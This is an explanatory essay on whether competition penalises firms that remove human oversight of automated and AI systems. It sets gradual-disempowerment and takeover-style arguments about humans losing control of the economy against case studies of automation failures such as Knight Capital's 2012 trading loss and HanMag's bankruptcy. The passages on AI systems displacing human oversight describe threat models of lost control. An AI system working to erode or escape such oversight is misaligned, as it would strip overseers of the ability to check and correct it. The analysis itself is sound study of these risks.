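# Catastrophic automation failures as a competitive check on delegating too much to AI

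## What is the claim that competition punishes reckless automation?

Delegation means letting an automated system take decisions or actions that a person used to take or approve. Companies have long let software recommend products, trade shares and route deliveries, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) may extend this to hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers. Human oversight means that a person can check, stop or reverse what the system does before it causes harm. Oversight takes time and adds to wage costs, and many writers on AI risk expect competition to eliminate it, because firms that pay for it will lose to firms that do not. Others reply that competition also ruins firms that drop oversight carelessly. Their usual example is Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm that lost more than $400 million to its own faulty software one morning in 2012 and soon lost its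 independence.

### The displacement argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps. In the economy, this would happen through ordinary competition. The authors expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Firms can also copy these systems for the price of computing power and run them around the clock, so capital flows to the firms that rely on them most. A firm that insists on strict human oversight gives up part of this advantage, and they expect it to end up "at a significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps unable to compete at all. This can happen without any manager wanting it, because managers who resist the pressure lose their place to those who give in.

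In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly argue that firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind, that each gain in efficiency deepens dependence on AI, and that replacing human managers comes to look inevitable because "to do otherwise courts immediate economic disadvantage". In the "Production Web" scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), some executives recognise the danger, but any firm that brings back human oversight falls decisively behind. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues that human overseers stay essential for as long as people can compete at the task. Monitoring is itself a task, so on this view the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time".

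Kulveit et al. and Hendrycks et al. argue from the logic of competition and don't estimate the size of the disadvantage. They also focus mainly on the money and time saved by removing a human check, but somebody has to pay for the errors that the check would have caught.

### The reply

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They accept that firms will always be tempted to remove human bottlenecks and let AI systems finish large tasks from end to end. But this makes the work harder to follow and control, and they expect the resulting risks to "act as a natural check against ceding too much control". They want regulation to reinforce that check, but they expect it to come mostly from market forces.

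Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the field. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and fell behind after losing its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped to cause these commercial failures. That is plausible, but the evidence covers only a handful of companies in one heavily watched industry, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence. The example is therefore better evidence that competition punishes recklessness with a regulator's help than that it does so alone.

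The reply also applies only to over-delegation, which means delegating beyond the point where the expected losses from failure exceed the gains. A firm that hands a task to a system more reliable than its own staff has not over-delegated, so there is no reason to expect competition to punish it. If AI systems become good enough, human oversight could disappear even if the reply is entirely correct.

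### How one firm's failure could discipline others

A failure can act on an industry through three channels.

Selection changes the mix of firms without any firm changing its own practices. After a catastrophic failure, a firm closes, shrinks or sells itself, and more careful rivals pick up its customers. Selection works mainly through ruin, a loss that ends a firm or its independence. Its speed depends on the ruin rate, which is a firm's probability of ruin per year. The market selection hypothesis, the claim that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit, relies on the same process.

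Market discipline consists of penalties from investors, customers and lenders that make a surviving firm change its behaviour. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the customers' role, drawing on the economics of product safety. Customers who can tell that a product is dangerous avoid it or pay less for it, and the firm's reputation suffers. Lawsuits and tighter regulation may follow. A firm that expects to face the same customers and regulators for many years therefore has a reason to spend on safety before anything goes wrong.

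Learning is the channel that requires the fewest disasters. Rivals see what happened to the failed firm and keep or restore their own checks, so a single disaster could in principle reform an industry, whereas selection needs many. Something similar can happen inside one organisation. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes managers who see strong test scores and order staff to use an AI system, after which errors accumulate, trust falls and employees quietly restrict the system to uses they consider safe.

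### The break-even condition

Suppose that removing oversight saves a firm G dollars a year, raises the yearly probability of a catastrophic failure by q, and that such a failure costs the firm L dollars. On average, removing oversight pays when

G > q × L, or equivalently when q < G / L.

Suppose a firm saves $10 million a year by dropping oversight, and a failure would lose it $460 million, roughly what Knight Capital lost. The firm breaks even if dropping oversight adds 10/460, or about 2.2 percentage points, to the annual probability of failure, which is one extra failure in 46 years. If it adds only 1 point, the firm gains $5.4 million a year on average, and if it adds 5, the firm loses $13 million. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives Knight's loss as $440 million, which would move the break-even point to one extra failure in 44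 years.

Averages are a poor guide to what anyone in the industry would see. At exactly the break-even rate, a firm that removes oversight has an 80% chance of going ten years without the extra failure and finishing $100 million ahead. This is a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, and most of the time a firm that takes it looks better managed than one that does not.

L is only the part of the loss that falls on the firm. If outsiders absorb three quarters of the $460 million, the break-even probability rises to 8.7% a year, and a far more reckless policy becomes profitable. G and L are also related. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that critical tasks may need more accurate and more expensive oversight, so the firms with the most to lose from a failure may also save the most by dropping the check. However, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) argues that firms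 which preserve human expertise recover faster from incidents and face less regulatory exposure. If so, the true G is smaller than the wage bill suggests, though this is a business case for a way of designing work, not a measured effect.

### Where the added probability comes from

Srivastava and Sah break the expected loss into parts that a firm can influence separately:

expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × S

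P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for instance by producing a wrong output. A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at that level of automation, and S is the average size of the loss when harm occurs. The formula assumes that only failures cause harm and that the level of automation does not change how often the system fails.

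If every failed output that the system carries out does harm, the middle term, P(H | F, A), is the probability that a failed output gets carried out. The term is useful because engineers can measure and reduce that probability. It depends on how quickly someone detects the failure, whether a person can override the system and how fast a kill switch works. Srivastava and Sah score automation on decision authority, difficulty of override and slowness of detection, and take the worst of the three scores as A, reasoning that one bad score is enough to let harm through. An automated safeguard, a control that blocks or halts a system by rule, also lowers this term and doesn't need a person at the moment of failure.

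The break-even probability q is then P(F) multiplied by the rise in P(H | F, A) when the firm removes oversight, summed over a year's decisions.

Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures get through, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% get through and the expected loss is $225,000. Review costs $100,000 a month and prevents $1,050,000 in losses, so abolishing it would cost the lender a net $950,000 a month. The numbers are invented, and the example is an easy case for oversight because a lender with about 25 harmful failures a month would notice the problem within weeks, whereas it would get no such feedback from a failure that happens once in 46 years.

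Their attempt to apply the formula to Knight Capital is less convincing. They set the $440 million loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, their estimate of the firm's maximum exposure, and conclude that P(F) was about 98% per software deployment. But a single actual loss is not an average over all possible losses, and a firm whose deployments failed 98% of the time would probably not have survived as long as Knight did. Their estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83% depends on the same mistake. They present the work as theory, leave empirical tests to others, and concede that heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight, in which case the second assumption fails.

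The theory implies that the cost-minimising level of automation falls when failures are more likely or more severe, and rises as systems become more reliable. More reliable AI therefore weakens the competitive check unless the possible loss grows at least as fast as the failure rate shrinks.

### What changes when rivals are racing

The break-even inequality ignores competitors. A firm that keeps oversight while rivals drop it may lose its market as well as the yearly saving, and this is the central point of the displacement argument. *To regulate or not* (2019) sets out a family of models of AI development races that captures this risk. Two developers compete for a prize, and each plays safe or unsafe. Unsafe play is v times as fast but leads to a disaster with probability p. In the version in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), an unsafe player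 that has a disaster loses everything it has gained, which is about as harshly as a market could punish recklessness.

The result follows from the players' average payoffs, with the prize per round of the race set to 1 and small earnings along the way ignored. Two safe players each average 1/2 and two unsafe players each average (1 − p)v/2, so everyone is better off under universal safety when p exceeds 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize and averages (1 − p)v, while the safe player gets next to nothing. Against an opponent equally likely to be either type, safe play averages 1/4 and unsafe play 3(1 − p)v/4, so safe play does better only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3v).

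If unsafe development is 50% faster, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) summarises this work as showing that, between the two thresholds, safe behaviour is preferred but not selected, and regulation has to close the gap. Unsafe play therefore spreads even if it ends in ruin three times out of four. The model assumes developers are racing for a single prize, whereas most companies deciding whether to keep human reviewers do not stand to lose their whole market. Where many suppliers share the customers, companies lose less by being cautious, and the simple break-even condition is a better approximation. The model still shows that a ruinous penalty is not enough in itself.

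Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people into a similar race. They paired 338 participants, who chose each round between one safe step and one and a half unsafe steps. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. Participants responded more to each other. They played unsafe more often after an opponent had done so, and tended to do so when they were behind. These last two findings are exploratory, and the participants were not executives with a company to lose. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a bigger private penalty produces more caution under competition.

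### What the reply needs in order to work

For competition to offset the gains from full automation, several things have to hold together.

- Failures have to be frequent enough. At one extra failure per firm in 46 years, an industry of ten reckless firms would see one about every five years, and an industry of three would wait about fifteen.

- The firm that causes a failure has to pay for it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a different harm, the consumer spending that disappears when firms replace workers, but the logic carries over. Each firm keeps the whole saving from automation while most of the damage falls on rivals, so firms that foresee the harm perfectly still over-automate. Askell and colleagues give the example of a faulty brake, which can injure pedestrians who never bought the car. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes legal liability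 as one way to return such costs to the company.

- Managers have to anticipate the failure and control the decision to delegate. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, employees hand over more work than their organisation would want, because delegation spares them effort. A firm can over-delegate without any executive having chosen to.

- Rivals and customers have to see the failure. Legibility is how easily outsiders can see that a failure happened, what it cost and what caused it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms have done.

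- Competitors must not all share the failure. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes many firms or systems fail at the same time, which leaves few careful rivals to take over the customers and little reason for investors to single anyone out.

- Society has to survive the failure. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy is little consolation, since "it might take down civilization with it". Kulveit and colleagues worry about something quieter, a gradual and irreversible loss of human control, which could proceed through profitable decisions without any single failure for the market to punish.

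## What happened to Knight Capital in August 2012?

Knight was a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell shares with its own money and earns the small difference between the two prices. In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares and did most of its market making with automated models. The main public account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

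The failure began with a software update that Knight made for competitive reasons. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Gandel (2012), in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*, reported that the exchange meant it partly to take business from Knight. Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part, and began installing it on 27 July. The exchange had set the launch date, but the SEC did not find that Knight had rushed the work.

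### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

Knight's order router, SMARS, filled each customer order by sending one or more smaller orders to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had also done this, with a counter that stopped it when it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The counter no longer stopped Power Peg after that, and nobody noticed because Knight no longer used the function.

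Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg. The flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a yes-or-no marker, would now switch on the new function. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them.

On the morning of 1 August, seven of the eight servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the other one the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but SMARS never received that information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million executions in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended holdings in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did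 not own and would have to buy them back.

Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, according to the SEC. It first announced a loss of $440 million, which is why both figures circulate. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2012, lists a trading loss of $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with legal and professional costs. Either amount was more than twice the firm's pre-tax profit for 2011.

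Most of the damage fell on Knight itself. Its trades moved prices, so some other traders got worse deals than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. Knight denied any harm to clients in a statement reprinted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). Knight is a favourable case for the idea that competition punishes recklessness, because it paid for most of its own mistake and the size of its loss was public within two days.

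### Why nobody stopped it in time

Knight had chances to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30. It had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

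Once trading began, senior staff quickly noticed a large volume of positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened and sent no automatic warnings. It didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them, and it ran late and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy.

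Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have tripped almost at once. The pace was probably uneven, but at the average rate even a $200 million limit would have tripped in under two minutes. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown that halted some strategies when losses passed a threshold. SMARS had no similar shutdown, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it.

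Knight had no procedure for such incidents, so it relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old Power Peg code then handled incoming orders on those servers too, and they began to malfunction like the eighth. The SEC did not estimate how much of the loss this step caused.

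Knight lacked a limit that regulation already required. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and began to apply in July 2011, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above a preset capital threshold. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

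Knight had also had a less costly warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate real price quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Firms that learn from small failures can avoid large ones without anyone going under, but Knight learned only how to avoid repeating the same accident.

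### How a trading loss cost Knight its independence

Knight's shares closed at $10.33 on 31 July and at $2.58 two days later, a fall of 75% according to the Washington Examiner's *News Summary* (2012). Yet the trading loss was only about 31% of the $1.46 billion of shareholders' equity Knight reported at the end of 2011, so on paper the firm could absorb it.

A loss of confidence nearly put Knight out of business. In a notice about its rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) explained that the trading loss had frightened customers and trading partners and caused a liquidity crisis that threatened its ability to operate. Knight relied on short-term funding and could have lost its daily sources of money. Its auditor's report, in *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data*, included a warning dated 5 August that the loss raised "substantial doubt" about whether the firm could continue. The reaction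 of customers and lenders can therefore do a firm much more harm than the original loss, and can do so within days.

Before the market opened on 6 August, six investors (Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade) rescued Knight with $400 million (Knight Capital Group, 2012). In return they received preferred shares paying 2%, which they could convert into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, about 42% below the price on 2 August. Full conversion would give them about 73% of the company. Knight also agreed to add three directors to its board.

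Existing shareholders had no vote on the deal. The exchange's rules would normally have required one, but Knight used an exception for cases where the delay would put a company's survival at risk. The deal cut their stake to about 27%, though it probably also saved them from losing everything.

Some of the investors had their own reasons to keep Knight in business. Getco was a competitor, and Stifel and TD Ameritrade were customers. Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor* reported that in the previous quarter Stifel had sent Knight 38% of its market orders in NYSE-listed shares, and TD Ameritrade had sent 9%. Being useful to customers gives a firm a better chance of rescue than its conduct alone might justify.

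Customers came back gradually. Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012) reported that two large brokerages resumed sending orders as soon as the rescue was in place. In September, Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported trading volumes that showed customers had stayed away beyond the first few days. In its annual report, Knight Capital Group acknowledged that some clients had left for good, but said its client business had "rebounded rather quickly". In one division, volumes were nearly back to their old level by the end of September. Without the accident and other one-off costs, market making would have earned $127 million before tax in 2012, about half of what it earned in 2011. Knight blamed the drop partly on the accident and partly on quieter markets.

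In December 2012 Knight agreed to merge with Getco. In February 2013, with the merger pending, Knight's shares stood at $3.74, about two and a half times the rescuers' conversion price but still 64% below the price on the eve of the accident. Shareholders who thought the merger price was too low filed several lawsuits, but the firms combined on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings. Virtu Financial, another electronic trading firm, bought KCG in 2017.

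In October 2013, the SEC imposed a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the trading loss, in what it called its first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The merger had already happened, so a subsidiary of KCG paid the penalty. The settlement also required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, and to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agreed alternatives.

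### What "destroyed" means here

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, describe the event as a "collapse" that ruined the firm. This is fair, since Knight lost its independence within a year. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a survey of software failures, more precisely attributes that loss to an acquisition.

But Knight did not go bankrupt or close. Its brokerage subsidiary kept trading under the new parent company, and much of its business returned within weeks. This is weak selection, since the main change was in who owned the firm. The SEC's findings don't cover Getco's controls, so they don't show that the new owners were more careful. The most definite pressure to improve came from the settlement, so, as with Cruise, it is hard to separate the market's effect from the regulator's.

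### Would human approval have prevented it?

People often draw the lesson that Knight handed too much to its machines. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014), a paper on high-speed trading, claims that people would have caught such a failure earlier when every order passed through human hands. That is probably true, because a clerk would soon have noticed that he was filling the same order repeatedly. But Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second that morning, and a firm that insisted on approving each one would have had to leave the business. Approving the 212 customer orders would not have helped either, because those orders were genuine and the error arose after they had entered the router.

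Senior staff saw the positions, engineers worked on the fault, and, according to INSEAD Knowledge, exchange officials noticed the strange trades and warned Knight that it was the source. But the system was so fast that there was little time to stop it. Popper (2012), in the *New York Times*, put the cost at about $10 million a minute, so even a well-trained team that needed ten minutes to find the right switch would have lost around $100 million.

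Knight's staff detected the problem early, although Srivastava and Sah blame the outcome partly on "limited real-time monitoring". Staff lacked a quick way to stop the problem and clear guidance on when to do so. Min and Borch explain this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of tight coupling, in which the output of one part of a system feeds straight into the next with little slack. This leaves people too little time to intervene, even when they can see that something is wrong.

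A second technician reviewing the installation before trading began would have been the human check with the best chance of preventing the failure. During the failure itself, an automated safeguard would have worked better than a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson and recommends verifying every server, removing unused code, sorting alerts by importance and automating rollback (returning to the previous version of the software). However, Knight's staff spread the fault to seven more servers when they rolled back the software by hand, and an automated rollback could have done the same thing faster unless it also stopped the flow of orders.

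Automated safeguards have weaknesses too. They catch only the problems their designers had in mind. Knight already had a rule that capped the price of its orders, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened, for use in the opening auction. Min and Borch report Perrow's argument that safety features can also make accidents more likely by adding complexity or breeding overconfidence. Claims that any one control "would have" saved Knight also call for some caution. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) points out that the SEC's order compares the firm's conduct with the rules and is not a full explanation of the accident. The order gives little idea of what the staff believed was happening at the time, so it is easy to overrate what they should have noticed. The case for a capital limit is stronger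 than the case for other controls because a limit does not depend on staff noticing a problem.

This complicates the argument that Knight's fate deters firms from giving up human control. A rival that studied the case could keep its trading fully automated and spend its money on better limits, which would make it safer than Knight without putting more people in charge. The penalty for recklessness can therefore be real and still leave the displacement argument largely intact, because it encourages firms to control losses by whatever means is cheapest.

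Human approval does not guarantee that control. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems that connect AI models to options trading. Of the 22 that can place orders, 17 can do so without a person approving each one. Two brokers' products require the customer to approve every order, but both still allow unlimited losses. Fourteen systems can sell options without holding anything to cover them, and one approved order of that kind is enough to create a potentially unlimited loss. Only 10 of the 22 had a complete limit that checks orders before they reach the market, the type of control that Knight lacked in 2012.

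## How often do automation failures ruin firms?

Estimating how often automation failures ruin firms requires knowing how many firms they have ruined and how many ran the same risk. Journalists, courts and regulators have left a patchy record of the ruined firms and almost no record of how many firms were exposed to that risk.

The table sorts Knight and five later failures by what happened to the firm. People remember these cases because they were dramatic, so they probably make automation failures look more damaging than they usually are.

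| Firm | What failed | Loss against the firm's resources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HanMag Securities, 2013 | Options-trading software | 231% of equity | Bankrupt |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Order router | 31% of equity | Rescued, then merged |
| Zillow, 2021 | House-price forecasts | About 28% of cash and investments | Closed the business line |
| Cruise, 2023–24 | Robotaxis | No single loss; General Motors stopped paying | Closed the business line |
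| Everbright Securities, 2013 | Share-trading system | About 3% of net assets, penalties included | Damaged, but survived |
| RepricerExpress users, 2014 | Price-setting tool | Unknown for most sellers | Amazon cancelled most of the sales |

### A broker that went bankrupt

HanMag Securities was a small South Korean broker that specialised in futures and options. In March 2013 it bought a licence for automated trading software, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. Someone entered variables such as interest rates before the market opened, and the software then traded on them automatically. On 12 December an employee entered the number of days remaining divided by 0 instead of 365.

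The software had no limit on how much it would pay or how little it would accept. HanMag could have sold one option for 32.5 points that morning, but the software offered to sell it for 0.51. It also bid 62.65 points for an option on sale at 34.55. HanMag made 39,000 loss-making trades in 143 seconds (PostTrade 360, 2025). *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* (Song, 2014) reports that the firm had about 20 billion won of equity and lost 46.2 billion. At the average rate, the losses would have wiped out its equity in about a minute.

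HanMag asked the exchange to hold back settlement, but the exchange refused and paid the winners the next day. Many of them returned their gains, but Cassia Capital, a hedge fund that had made about 36 billion won, did not. Korean law lets a party cancel a contract that it made by mistake, but generally not if the mistake came from its own gross negligence. The courts found that HanMag had been grossly negligent and saw no proof that Cassia had knowingly exploited the error, so HanMag lost its main legal way of getting the money back.

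A court declared HanMag bankrupt in February 2015. When the bankruptcy closed more than ten years later, creditors had received 3.4 billion of the 43.5 billion won they claimed, less than 8%, according to Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reports that every other member of the exchange's derivatives platform lost part of the money it had paid into a shared default fund. HanMag's recklessness therefore cost its competitors money, although a competitive check should leave them better off.

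People disagree about whether to blame the software or the employee. The Korea Times (2015) called the event a "fat finger" mistake, the market's term for a typing error. The Financial Services Commission's *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014), which the Korean regulator published a month after the loss, attributes it to "system errors". Both descriptions fit, because a person made the error and a system with no price limits turned it into thousands of trades before anyone could react.

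HanMag is the best example here of selection working as the reply to the displacement argument predicts, because a less careful firm failed while more careful ones survived. Sang Uk Park, an official at the Korea Exchange, said in 2025 that HanMag had been one of the few participants without an automatic kill switch, and that its managers had encouraged traders to put profit ahead of the risk rules. But Park also said that losses had already reduced HanMag's capital, so selection removed a small firm that was in trouble anyway.

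### A broker that survived a larger error

Four months before HanMag's collapse, Everbright Securities, one of China's largest brokers, made a similar mistake on a larger scale. At 11:02 on 16 August 2013, its automated system for exploiting small price differences placed an order for 80 million yuan of shares and did not get the usual feedback. The company's president told reporters that the system then repeated its orders, according to Beijing Review (2013). Knight's router had also kept buying because it never got confirmation that its orders were complete.

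Everbright's system sent 26,082 unintended orders worth 23.4 billion yuan in two seconds, and 7.27 billion yuan went through, according to Shanghai Daily's *Stock surge blamed on flaws in the system*. The main Shanghai share index jumped almost 6% within minutes. The purchases came to more than half of the firm's net capital, a regulatory measure of a broker's financial cushion, which Everbright Securities (2013) had reported as 13.1 billion yuan at the end of 2012. Yet the firm lost only 194 million yuan that day, probably in part because it bought shares in large companies at close to market prices, whereas HanMag's software ignored market prices.

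Everbright's largest cost came from what its managers did after the failure. Before telling the public what had happened, the firm sold 1.85 billion yuan of shares through exchange-traded funds and bet on a fall in the index, making 87.2 million yuan. The regulator treated this as insider trading. Shanghai Daily's *Everbright slapped with record fine* (2013) reports a penalty of 523.3 million yuan, a ban on trading with the firm's own money, and lifetime bans for four executives.

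The press gave conflicting figures for the loss. *Everbright releases report on trading error* (Shi 2013) put both the trading loss and the fine at 523 million yuan, and Finextra added the two together. But the 87.21 million yuan of confiscated profit plus a fine of five times that amount comes to 523.3 million, so the reported "loss" is almost certainly the penalty. The actual trading loss and the penalty together come to about 717 million yuan, or 3% of the firm's net assets, and even Finextra's total would be less than 5%.

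The damage looks more serious when compared with a year's profit. Shi (2014), in *Everbright's stock earnings slumped in 2013*, reported that net profit fell 79% in 2013, to 212 million yuan, although revenue rose 11%. The company recovered, and Everbright Securities raised about 8.9 billion Hong Kong dollars when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2016. Its majority owner was a state group, which may have reassured customers and lenders in a way that Knight could not.

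The regulator blamed design flaws after its preliminary investigation found no evidence of human error, though here too the press wrote of a fat finger. WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe* quotes a spokesperson citing faulty program calls and a failed control on order quotas. Like Knight, Everbright had no working automatic limit when its system failed.

### Two businesses that closed inside larger companies

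Zillow, an American property website, failed slowly. Its Zillow Offers business used an algorithm to forecast house prices, bought homes and tried to resell them at a profit. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It ended the quarter with 9,790 homes, more than three times as many as at the start, and by then most were worth less than Zillow had paid, GeekWire reported. In November Zillow said it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff.

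Zillow's house-trading business lost $881 million in 2021. A company statement on ChartExchange lists $3.2 billion in cash and investments at the end of the third quarter. Profits from Zillow's other businesses limited the whole company's loss for the year to $528 million, a figure from Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Comes Off The Ropes Swinging With Solid Q4 IMT Performance*. A company that only traded houses might not have survived the same forecasts.

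It is unclear how much of this was the algorithm's fault. Zillow first blamed a labour shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Its chief executive, Rich Barton, later told investors that the error rate in its forecasts had been "far more volatile than we ever expected possible", The Real Deal (2021) reports. Zillow also said that the business would need too much capital to become consistently profitable, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

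Online Marketplaces adds that Zillow was buying heavily to match its rival Opendoor. If that is right, the algorithm supplied bad prices, and managers under competitive pressure decided to buy thousands of homes at those prices. The buying took months, so they had plenty of time to stop it. The case is weak evidence that removing human oversight is dangerous, and better evidence that competition can push a firm into the kind of mistake it later punishes.

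Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, closed after losing a licence. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and misrepresentation of safety information, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. By then it had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, roughly its whole profit for 2023, but most of that paid for years of development, not the accident.

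Automation clearly caused the dragging, since a human driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car. Its role in the closure is less clear, because Cruise was losing money before the accident and the regulator's complaint was partly about the company's candour. General Motors might have given up on an expensive project anyway, though perhaps later.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to Waymo as the cautious rival that gained, and for a time after Cruise's suspension it was the only company offering driverless rides to the public in San Francisco. However, Waymo had started years earlier and had a wealthy parent, Alphabet, so it might have led even without Cruise's accident. Its cars also drive without anyone at the wheel, so the market rewarded more careful testing of automation rather than keeping people in control.

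### Small sellers and a shared tool

From 7pm to 8pm on 12 December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a tool that automatically adjusted prices to keep them competitive, put thousands of products on Amazon's British site on sale for a penny each. The sellers were independent businesses. The tool's maker promised that it would work "without constant attention", according to The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch*.

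Go2Games, a video game retailer, was holding its Christmas party and did not at first notice the glitch that priced its goods on Amazon at a penny. It would have lost well over £350,000 if every order had gone through, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*. Amazon said it cancelled the "vast majority" of the purchases, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014). Go2Games still shipped £10,990.78 of goods, according to its owner in Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), or about 3% of what it might have lost. Other sellers lost up to $30,000, according to Smith's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014).

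Some sellers warned that they could close in the new year. There is no public tally of how many did, and nobody can compare most of the losses with the firms' capital because small private firms rarely publish detailed accounts. Nobody disputes that the software caused the losses, but the sellers bore them and the software's maker stayed in business. Another software company bought the maker in 2020, and ChannelX's *Repricer.com & RepricerExpress merge to create best-in-class repricing solution* (2020) reported that the combined product would change prices over 100 million times a day.

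Cancellation decided the outcome for Go2Games and could have saved HanMag. Exchanges differ on whether to cancel mistaken trades. Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16* explains that the exchange let Everbright's trades stand because every order followed the trading rules. It lists other mistaken trades that stood, at Fubon in Taiwan and Mizuho in Japan in 2005 and at Emkay in India in 2012, and notes that American exchanges cancelled obvious errors by Goldman Sachs a few days after Everbright's. Several of these were simple human mistakes. Whether an error ruins a firm depends partly on the rules of the market where it happens, however careful the firm was.

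South Korea changed its rules after HanMag failed. The exchange began to reject or correct orders too far from the last price, offered brokers a way to cancel all their orders at once, and later created a scheme to relieve firms after large mistaken trades. These changes protect the market, but they also give a firm as careless as HanMag a better chance of surviving. As regulators make markets safer, fewer firms are ruined by such mistakes, so selection against careless firms weakens.

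### Why nobody knows the rate

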